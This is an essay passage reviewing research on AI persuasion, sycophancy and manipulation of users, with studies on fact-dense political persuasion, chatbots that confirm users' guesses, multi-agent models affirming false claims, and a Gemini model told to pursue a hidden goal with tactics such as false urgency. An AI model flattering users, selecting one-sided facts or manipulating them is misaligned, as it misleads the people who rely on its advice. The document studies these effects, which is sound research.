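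Another defence is to warn people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that a model can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. Some participants also learned which side the model had been told to argue for. As the title indicates, the approach gave some protection. A general warning could also make people discount honest advice, but knowing which way a model leans gives them a better idea of what it might have left out.

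### More claims and lower accuracy

In politics there is often no correct conclusion, but the claims used to support one can still be true or false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

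About 81 per cent of all the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 62 per cent accurate when instructed to use facts and 78 per cent accurate when given other instructions. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether lies persuade better than truths by telling one model to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

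The listener may also have heard more true claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At the accuracy rates above, that is roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones when told to use facts, compared with no more than 8 true and about 2 false otherwise. The extra persuasion could have come from the additional true claims, from the false ones, or from the impression that the model knew a lot. The results do show that people did not discount the less accurate conversations enough to make them less persuasive.

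### Why the findings on truth advantage differ

Most of the disagreement between these studies fits the pattern Jones and colleagues found. People chose conspiracy theories they were unsure about, so one would expect truthful arguments to have little or no advantage with them. The quiz takers already knew most of the answers, and truthful arguments did better with them once the calculation accounts for that. Political opinions are a different case because there was no agreement on whether the model's conclusion was true, and people could not quickly check dozens of claims.

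The rest depends on the sender. A model that refuses to lie, concedes when its position makes no sense, or has been told to be accurate will persuade people of truths more than falsehoods, even if its readers believe everything it writes. An experiment on whether people can tell truth from falsehood therefore needs a model that argues equally hard for both sides. An experimenter who wants to know how a particular product changes its users' beliefs should leave its ordinary safeguards in place.

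Feedback affects how far people trust the source next time, so it cannot help them evaluate the first false answer they hear. Jones and colleagues found that trust in models began high. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, 83 per cent of the participants who disagreed with the model were persuaded. When trust starts that high, learning that the source was right can raise it only a little, so feedback matters mostly when the source was wrong.

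### When the receivers are models

Models increasingly read messages from other models, and they can fail the same kind of test. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, ran groups of 32 agents, all running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Over eight rounds, each agent read messages from some of the others and judged whether a claim was true. When the claim was one of four false ones about climate, most agents usually ended up judging it true, even in many groups where three-quarters had started out right.

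Fukushima then negated each false claim to make it true, and 98 to 100 per cent of the agents finished on the right side. The agents had tended to affirm whatever statement they were given, so a test with only true statements would have made the groups look like excellent judges of the truth.

The bias was not universal. Groups based on a Qwen model of similar size did not simply follow the wording, and tests of single agents based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not detect the bias.

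## Are users better off for having listened?

Users are often better off for having listened when the question has a right answer. In one broad experiment, a few minutes with a chatbot made people's answers to such questions more accurate, even though the chatbot favoured whatever they were already inclined to do. But chatbots can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. How much people like a chatbot is a poor guide to whether its advice helps them.

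Researchers measure receiver benefit by comparing the decisions of people randomly assigned to use a model with those of people who decide without it. They should score confidence separately from accuracy, because a model can make users more accurate and still leave them worse off. In the earlier bet, a user wins 1 unit if right and loses 2 if wrong. A user who is right 60 per cent of the time, and knows it, declines. If a model makes that user right 65 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident, the user accepts and loses 0.05 units on average.

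Many experiments on agreeable models have no control group of people who decide without a model. They compare an agreeable model with a disagreeable one, so a difference between the groups might mean that the agreeable model harmed users or that the disagreeable one helped them.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that a chatbot can mislead a perfectly rational user without telling her anything false. In the paper's model, the user has seen some evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, P(h given d₀). She picks one hypothesis, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot which one she picked. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁.

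If the examples come from the real world, her beliefs approach the truth as they accumulate, provided the truth is among her hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her an example of what she would see if her chosen hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this, so she applies Bayes' rule as usual. Her new probability for h, averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples she might have seen, is

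Σ [P(d₁ given h) × P(h given d₀) / Z(d₁)] × Z(d₁) = P(h given d₀)

The sum is over all possible examples. Bayes' rule divides by Z(d₁), which is how likely she thought the example d₁ was, given all her hypotheses. The chatbot also produces d₁ with probability Z(d₁), because it draws on the same hypotheses in the same proportions. The two factors cancel, so on average her beliefs after seeing an example are the same as before.

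Suppose 100 users are trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. Each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the numbers must be even and go up by 2, and a 40 per cent chance that they only have to be even. The second rule is the true one. The first rule allows only sets like 8-10-12. Suppose such sets make up 20 per cent of examples under the second.

Sixty users propose the first rule, and all of them see a set that goes up by 2. Of the 40 who propose the second, 8 also see such a set. These 68 users raise their probability for the wrong rule to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88 per cent, and the other 32 lower theirs to zero, so the average is still 60 per cent. If the examples had come from the true rule, only 20 users would have seen a set going up by 2, and the average would have fallen to 18 per cent.

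The average doesn't show what happens to individual users. A user who proposes the wrong rule a second time gets a second confirming example and becomes 97 per cent sure of the rule, although nothing she has seen since the start depended on which rule was true.

This result assumes that users propose rules in proportion to their probabilities. If all 100 had proposed the likelier rule instead, they would all have seen a confirming example, and the average belief in the wrong rule would have risen to 88 per cent. The result also assumes that users don't know how the chatbot chose its examples, since a user who knew would ignore them.

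### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 ran the game and supplied the later sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
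|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. This comparison was not planned, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, which may have affected that group's figures but probably does not explain a fivefold gap.

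The planned comparison between contradicting and confirming sequences was not significant (p = 0.14). Contradiction may have helped less than expected because a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but still fits another wrong rule, "even numbers going up in equal steps".

It is not clear that the default chatbot was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths point out that it had much the same effect as the chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. But a model that has just seen 2-4-6 might continue with 8-10-12 whatever the user guessed, which would confirm most people's guesses without depending on them. An opinion-change test on the user's guess could settle this. Batista and Griffiths themselves suggest several possible causes of the chatbot's behaviour, including training on ratings and a tendency to treat a guess as a request for verification. Their statistical test of whether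 the two chatbots were equivalent was also lenient. It allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points in how many people found the rule, which is more than the percentage who found it with either chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths told a fifth group's chatbot to validate people enthusiastically, but did not tell it how to choose sequences. In that group 11.8 per cent found the rule, so praise alone does not seem to have been what held people back. The experiment shows that the default chatbot was much less useful than random examples. It does not show that people would have done better alone, because no group worked without a chatbot.

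### Decisions with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who decided alone. Its 1,510 American participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, to chat for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or to chat with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

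Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 per cent supported the participant's leaning, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push participants further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations were supportive, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as when they decided alone.

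People can move closer together and still be wrong. The tasks with correct answers provide better evidence of benefit, and on these the ordinary chatbot reduced errors slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more confident, including on tasks with no correct answer, where higher confidence does not show that they chose well.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that slanted advice can help because users expect the slant and correct for it. Suppose an assistant adds 2 points to every business plan's score out of 10. A user who knows this subtracts 2 and recovers the unslanted score. If a new version adds 4 points and she still subtracts 2, she overrates every plan by 2. This would explain why extra sycophancy weakened the chatbot's effect. It would also explain why the effect was smaller for people who used AI less than weekly, since they had had less chance to learn about the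 slant. However, they may also have differed from frequent users in other ways.

Users can correct for a slant only if the advice still depends on the facts. In the ordinary chats, more than a third of the considerations went against the participant's leaning, and opinions moved closer together in chats where that share was larger. If a chatbot offers only examples that fit the user's guess, she can't recover any information about the facts by correcting for the slant.

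*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), which randomised whole groups, found a larger benefit. With a model facilitating, 52 of 92 groups (57 per cent) reached the correct decision, compared with 15 of 46 (33 per cent) without one. The model may have helped members use what they already knew rather than told them anything new, but the groups still made better decisions. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few groups.

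### Certainty, self-image and apologies

The evidence of harm is stronger for political opinions and personal conflicts. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which validated their view, questioned it, or had no special instructions, while a control group talked to it about cats and dogs (described in Hedrih, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 2026).

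Across the experiments, validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and questioning ones did the opposite. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, so the harm may depend on telling the model to be agreeable.

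The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme and certain, and validation for people's enjoyment. People therefore changed their attitudes largely in response to information, but that information was selected to favour their side, like the three good points about a bad bakery plan.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned a model had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Compared with a neutral model, an agreeable one did not make people rate themselves further above average or feel significantly more certain. It did leave them slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effects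 on self-image and certainty may depend on the topic or on what the agreeable model is compared with.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose actions were endorsed felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of people who had been given endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had been given disapproval.

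These experiments had no neutral model, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic. The experiments also don't show who was worse off. Online commenters had blamed the person in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had established who was at fault in the real ones. Someone who has done nothing wrong may be better off not apologising. To measure receiver benefit, researchers would need to follow the relationships and ask people later whether they were glad of what they had done.

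### Why people keep using agreeable models

People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the agreeable model more, and were more willing to return to it. They trusted a reply less when told that an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but the reply influenced them just as much. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased.

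Users may prefer agreement for reasons that have little to do with the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their chosen model understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared users' ratings with performance. They told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy above agreement, and under repeated pushback its final answer was correct on 82 per cent of questions, compared with 60 per cent for the default version. But when 200 people discussed policy with one of four versions, the accurate one got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, averaging 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default.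 Another 198 people got feedback from the models on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

The ratings may reflect the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions could have changed both. The experiment also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it does not show that people would choose a wrong answer over a right one.

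People may dislike getting less agreement than usual, but they do not seem to want more. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions were no more popular than the default, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, all of which slanted their considerations towards the user. Newer models were no more slanted than those from 2024.

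This preference weakens the expectation that receivers will abandon useless signals. In animals, selection can remove a harmful response whether or not they enjoy it. A user decides whether to come back partly by how the conversation felt, and may never find out how bad advice harmed her. An agreeable model could keep its users by making them feel understood, much as the sensitivity to colour that male fish exploit persists because it helps fish find food. Feeling understood benefits someone who wants it, but it doesn't help the woman with the bakery plan decide whether to invest.

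Usefulness still has some effect on people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want a chatbot for complex tasks and for tasks with a correct answer, and they preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships. It also describes an experiment in which participants rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

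### What users think a model knows

Users can get the most from an imperfect adviser only if they can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their own answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and the models' confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right. The models contained information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

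Showing people a model's uncertainty may not be enough to improve their answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three ways of displaying it to people answering difficult medical questions. Accuracy was between 62 and 65 per cent with the displays and 66 per cent without them, and the differences were not significant. The estimates may have understated the model's uncertainty. Checking did not always help either. One participant who reported verifying information carefully online and feeling very confident got only half the questions right.

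Experience with a model may not correct people's trust in it either, since the students in Jones and colleagues' study adjusted to an assistant's record only when they got feedback.

### What advice adds to what the user knew

The value of advice, like the information in it, depends on what the user already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore measures the marginal value of a model's information, A, to a person who already has information H:

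v(A given H) = v(H and A) − v(H)

Here v is how much a rational decision-maker could gain from the information. Suppose a user and a model are each right 65 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Neither judgement alone justifies a bet that wins 1 unit if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. But out of 100 questions, they will both be right on about 42 and both wrong on about 12. If the user bets only when they agree, he gains about 0.18 units per question. He would not bet without the model, so the whole gain is the model's marginal value.

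Guo, Hullman and colleagues apply the same idea to find information that people fail to use. In an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the value that a rational decision-maker could have gained from all the available information. People's unaided decisions contained about 15 per cent, and their decisions after seeing the AI's predictions contained about 30 per cent. Seeing the predictions doubled the value of people's decisions, but people would have done better by copying them. Guo and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that people are bad at telling when an AI is right.

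*ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that people and AI working together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The people may still have gained from the AI's help. If a person alone is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI alone 90 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent, the team does worse than the AI but the person is 10 points better off for having listened.

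*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests using these measurements to design explanations that could draw people's attention to useful information they overlook but the AI's predictions already reflect. However, the method cannot count information that the researchers did not record, and it measures what an ideal decision-maker could learn from people's decisions, not how well those people did. Like mutual information, it would give a perfect score to someone who answered every yes-or-no question wrong. Researchers therefore still need to compare how well people's own decisions turn out with and without the model.

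## Which cases do the tests get wrong or leave undecided?

The tests are least reliable when a true message persuades for a bad reason, or when a message changes the fact it describes. Experimenters can resolve many of these cases by adding another comparison. But a message can pass every comparison and still be manipulative, because philosophers judge manipulation by how a message influences people as well as by whether it is accurate or useful.

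### True claims that work through flattery or fear

Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the bakery plan that someone with her rare instinct for business will already have noticed that the rent is too high. The rent is too high, but she accepts the advice because she enjoyed the compliment, and she keeps her $20,000. The assistant would have approved the plan at a lower rent, so it passes the fact-change test, and she is better off for listening. A careful judge would still want to know whether the compliment could have led her to accept a wrong verdict just as easily.

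One conversation cannot show that. An experimenter would have to give similar users right and wrong verdicts, each with and without the compliment. With invented figures, the shares who accept the verdict might be:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No compliment | 80% | 40% |
| Compliment | 90% | 85% |

The compliment raises acceptance of right verdicts by 10 points and of wrong verdicts by 45, so the truth advantage falls from 40 points to 5.

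A test can also make the opposite mistake and find fault with a good warning because it frightens people. Suppose the woman has offered her house as security for the lease. A plain warning about this stops 30 per cent of people in her position from signing, and a vivid description of losing the house stops 60 per cent. If researchers attribute only the plain warning's effect to information, half the vivid warning's effect looks suspicious. But people who read the plain warning may not have thought about what it meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that graphic portrayals of smoking's dangers are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new.

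In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) offers a way to tell good uses of fear from bad ones. Fear makes people pay attention to things like an approaching tornado, and it works properly when it draws attention to whatever matters most in the situation. In one of his examples, Jill worries that her employer may lay people off. Her partner Jack reminds her of this while they argue about whose family to visit for the holidays, so that her anxiety will make her give in. Jill's fear may be justified, but it is irrelevant to the decision about the holidays.

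Experimenters can apply the fact-change test to an assistant's tone. If the lease puts only a small deposit at risk, the warning should become calmer. They can also ask people how likely they think the loss is. If the true figure is 20 per cent, a warning that moves people's estimates from 5 to 22 per cent has helped them, and one that moves them to 60 per cent has not. Neither check would expose Jack, because Jill's estimate of her chance of losing her job could be accurate. Someone has to judge whether the fact is relevant to the decision, and Noggle admits there is no set procedure for this.

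### True facts from one side

The fact-change test detects an assistant that finds three good points in every plan. A subtler assistant might work out which side the facts favour and mention only the facts on that side. It would pass the test, because its recommendation would be as good as that of an assistant that mentioned everything.

It would still mislead its users about how sure to be. Suppose there are six facts in favour of the bakery and four against. As before, the odds that the plan is sound start out even, each favourable fact doubles them, and each unfavourable one halves them. All ten facts make the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. The six favourable facts alone make them 64 to 1, or 98 per cent. A woman who hears only those six would accept a gamble that gains 1 unit if the plan is sound and loses 10 if it is not. At the true probability of 80 per cent, she would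 lose 1.2 units on average.

To detect this, researchers can ask users for a probability instead of a yes or no, and compare it with the probability that all the facts support. A one-sided message may still be better than none, so they can also use a baseline other than no message. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) compares a message with the others the sender could have sent. By its definitions, revealing part of the truth is deceptive when the sender could have revealed all of it, and a message is damaging if another one would have led the receiver to a better decision.

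If we applied this standard strictly to an assistant, almost every short answer would fail, because every summary leaves something out. A more practical question is whether the missing facts would have changed what the user did.

Users may also expect a slant. Sobel points out that readers of job references often discount the praise, and when they do, the exaggerations are lies but deceive nobody. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* raises the problem that if a signal's meaning is only how it shifts a receiver's probabilities, a deception that receivers already allow for may no longer count as one.

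A reader's example in the discussion below the essay shows how this can go wrong. A man is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. He knows that two-thirds of witnesses are honest and the rest send people in the opposite direction. If the object is to the north and a dishonest witness tells him "south", he should raise his probability for north from a quarter to a third, since the witness might be lying. By Skyrms's measure, the lie has given him 0.42 bits of information in favour of the truth. But he now thinks south is twice as likely as north, so he walks the wrong way.

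The squared-error measure works better here, since his error rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Receiver benefit also identifies the harm, because it depends on where he goes.

### Answers taken on trust

Suppose a man asks whether he can safely take two medicines together. The assistant correctly tells him that he can't, and he believes the answer but can't check it. If the assistant reliably gives the right answer about other pairs of medicines, it passes the fact-change test. How much the answer informs him depends on what he knows about the assistant.

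Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time on questions with two equally likely answers. For a user who knows this record, each answer carries 0.53 bits of information. Another user knows only that half of all assistants are this good and the other half guess at random. An assistant he picks at random has a 70 per cent chance of being right, so for him the same answer carries 0.12 bits. If he is 90 per cent confident in the answer anyway, his confidence matches the assistant's accuracy only by luck.

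Researchers should therefore state what they assume users know about the source. They should also test whether users trust an unreliable assistant less. Without feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not trust the unreliable assistant less. A student who got a right answer from the reliable assistant received useful information, but would probably have accepted a wrong answer just as readily. Both results are correct, and a single score for the conversation would hide one of them.

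### Advice that changes the outcome

Suppose an assistant tells every student before an exam that they will pass. It would say this whether or not they had studied, so it scores 0 on the fact-change test. If the encouragement calms them and raises the pass rate from 50 to 60 per cent, the assistant has helped them without telling them anything about how well prepared they were.

Scarantino's definition counts any change in probability as information, so an assistant's encouragement can carry information about whether students will pass even when the assistant knows nothing about them. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin for each student and encourages those who get heads. If 60 per cent of the encouraged students pass, compared with 55 per cent of all students, an onlooker could use the encouragement to help predict the results. Researchers can avoid this awkward result by measuring information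 about facts settled before the assistant replied, such as how much each student had studied, and counting any effect on the results as influence.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to score because more than one can be accurate. Suppose a student will keep revising if the assistant tells him he has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and that revising gives him that chance. If it tells him 30 per cent, he will give up, and his chance will fall to 30 per cent. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but the first has the greater receiver benefit because he wants to pass. The assistant could also tell him that his chance is 90 per cent if he keeps revising and 30 per cent if he stops. That would be true whatever he did, and it would show him why revising was worthwhile.

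### Questions of value

If a man asks an assistant whether to move his elderly mother into a care home, nobody can write an answer key for grading the advice, but the fact-change test can still help with part of the question. Most people would think it matters whether his mother wants to move, so an assistant that gives the same advice either way is probably ignoring something important.

The opinion-change test needs more care, because good advice should depend on some of the views the user shares. If he cares more about his mother's independence than her safety, the advice may reasonably change. It should not change merely because he hopes the assistant will approve of the move. An experimenter who treats both as "the user's opinion" will penalise an assistant for taking the user's values into account. One test should change his priorities, and another should change only the conclusion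 he hopes for.

Advice can also change the user's goals, which makes it unclear how to measure receiver benefit. Suppose that after several conversations the man comes to care less about his mother's independence. Moving her may be right by his new goals but wrong by his old ones, and none of the tests can determine which goals to use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theorist Keith Dowding's rule that political persuaders may not appeal to reasons they do not accept themselves. The rule might limit how people change one another's values, but it is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to accept a reason.

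### Comfort and useful false beliefs

A woman whose dog has just died asks an assistant to tell her she did everything she could. The assistant would say this to anyone, so the reply fails the fact-change test. A benchmark for personal matters might also count it as sycophancy. But if she wanted comfort and did not take the reply as a veterinary opinion, most people would see nothing wrong. Researchers could ask her before and after how likely it is that earlier treatment would have saved the dog. If her estimate stays the same, the assistant has comforted her without misleading her. If it falls, she may wait too long when her next dog has the same symptoms.

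Sometimes a signal helps its receiver by giving it a false belief. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, gives the example of pied babblers, a species of bird. Fledglings learn to associate an adult's purr call with food. After an alarm call, adults also purr when they have no food, and the fledglings follow them away from the predator. This purr misinforms the fledglings and may save their lives.

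Biologists disagree about whether to call this deception. Maynard Smith and Harper's definition requires harm to the receiver, so it excludes the purr. Birch proposes a definition that includes it. He calls a sender deceptive if it exploits a response that benefits the receiver in some other kind of situation, and the receiver responds only because the signal makes that situation more probable from its standpoint. Following a purring adult usually leads to food, and adults exploit this response by purring when there is none.

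Birch suggests that such cases are rare in animals because the sender has to know more than the receiver about both the situation and what would be best for the receiver in it, which is unusual. He does not discuss AI, but an assistant could have this advantage over a user. Its developers might also easily think it had the advantage when it did not, and the assistant would then be giving people false beliefs that did them no good.

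Researchers can describe the babblers accurately with these tests. The purr makes the fledglings' expectations less accurate, changes what they do and benefits them. The results would mislead only if researchers combined these measures into one score, or took the benefit as proof that the fledglings had learned something true. The echo that helped an overcautious user to bet is a similar case.

### Three accounts of manipulation

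Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Research on AI uses similar ideas. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert and most dangerous when people do not fully realise what is shaping their judgement.

This account does better than the fact-change test with the woman who accepted good advice because of a compliment. If she did not realise the compliment had swayed her, the assistant manipulated her, even though its verdict was right. An experimenter could test for this by telling some users in advance that the assistant compliments everyone. If the compliment does not sway those users, its effect on the others probably depended on their not knowing.

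But people can know exactly how someone is influencing them and still give in. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that if she was unable to resist, he coerced her, and if she was able to, she was swayed by a bad reason. That reply preserves the definition, but most people would still call an obvious guilt trip manipulative.

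Klenk also objects that, on this account, a salesman's ploy stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it. Whether he manipulates her would then depend on how alert she is, and she may seem partly to blame if she fails to notice. The fact-change test avoids this problem because its result depends on what the sender does. An assistant that praises every plan fails the test whether or not its users know that it praises them all.

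On Noggle's account, manipulating someone means trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. The account covers irrelevant truths and deliberate omissions as well as lies. It also covers temptation, which the signalling tests can miss. If an assistant tells a recovering gambler tonight's odds, the information may be accurate and relevant to placing a bet, but it strengthens a desire he is trying not to act on.

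It is hard to decide whose ideals count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer. The 1996 version depends on whether the manipulator regards the belief or emotion as faulty. That works for a swindler, who knows that his story is false, but a language model may not regard anything as faulty in the required sense. Other philosophers use objective ideals. An experimenter could apply those to a model's output, but would still have to decide which facts were relevant and how much fear was appropriate.

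Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and who disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. He first called this disregard "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" wrongly suggested that manipulators were lazy, when many plan their tricks with great care.

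This account is the easiest of the three to extend to preference training. Klenk describes a typical manipulator as one who would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. An experimenter could similarly ask whether an answer would have earned the same rating in training if its reasons had been bad. If so, the training was indifferent to reasons in roughly Klenk's sense, whether or not the model has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his view among several ways to count an algorithm's influence as manipulation. Another traces the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it.

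Taken literally, though, the definition can miss manipulation that uses one-sided facts. Its second condition requires the manipulator to be indifferent to whether he reveals reasons for doing what he wants the user to do. An adviser who takes care to give only genuine reasons for investing, and leaves out every reason against it, doesn't meet that condition, because he does care about revealing reasons for investing. Comparing the user's confidence with what all the facts support works better in that case.

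Klenk's definition may also count encouragement before an exam as manipulation, if the assistant gives it without regard to the student's reasons for confidence. But Klenk does not mean the word as a criticism, and he suspects that manipulation is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with young children.

### Can a helpful influence still be manipulative?

Most philosophers who write about manipulation think it can be objectionable even when it benefits the person manipulated. Otherwise, they could settle the debate about well-meant nudges, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria, by showing that people ate better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have been right to do it, but it would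 have been better to help her another way.

One explanation is that manipulation treats a person as a device to operate. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason suits him as well as a good one if it works. Massimo Renzo argues that treating someone this way is a problem even when the manipulator wants her to achieve her own goal, because he does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

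The strongest objection to using the signalling tests to judge advice is that manipulative advice can pass them. An assistant might get people to take their medicine by finding out what each of them is most ashamed of and exploiting it. If it recommended only medicines they needed, its advice would depend on the facts, so it would pass the fact-change test. Their health would improve, so it would also score well on receiver benefit. Yet few people would want an assistant to treat them this way.

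Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to reason, but it involves outcome harm only if it succeeds and the person ends up worse off. The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses outcomes, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot substitute one measurement for the other.

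The best reply to the objection is that the signalling tests are meant to measure what a message conveyed and what effect it had, not to settle what is permissible. Showing that a babbler's purr misinforms its fledglings does not show that the babbler has done anything wrong. The reply is sound, but it means that good results on these tests do not prove that an assistant treats its users with respect.

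Philosophers also disagree about what respect requires. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is often benign and sometimes valuable, as in courtship. Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes a right the person would have had anyway.

Experiments can still show how far a compliment moves people, and whether it would move them as far towards a bad decision. But they cannot show whether the assistant owed the woman with the bakery plan a plain explanation of the rent, given that the compliment saved her $20,000.

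## Can the tests be run on models in use?

Researchers can run the tests on models in use, but developers and governments have mostly published one part of them at a time. Some evaluations measure how far a model moves people, and others measure how often it flatters or tries to manipulate them. Neither kind shows whether people made better decisions. Records of real conversations show how often advice looks harmful, but not what users would have done without it.

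### What developers and governments measure

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, measured both a model's behaviour and people's responses. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one option. Another third chatted with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was given a hidden goal and told not to deceive. The rest chatted with a version that was also told to use manipulative tactics.

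The researchers counted eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and actions about equally. Both beat the cards on most measures in finance, but in health the version with only the goal strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did.

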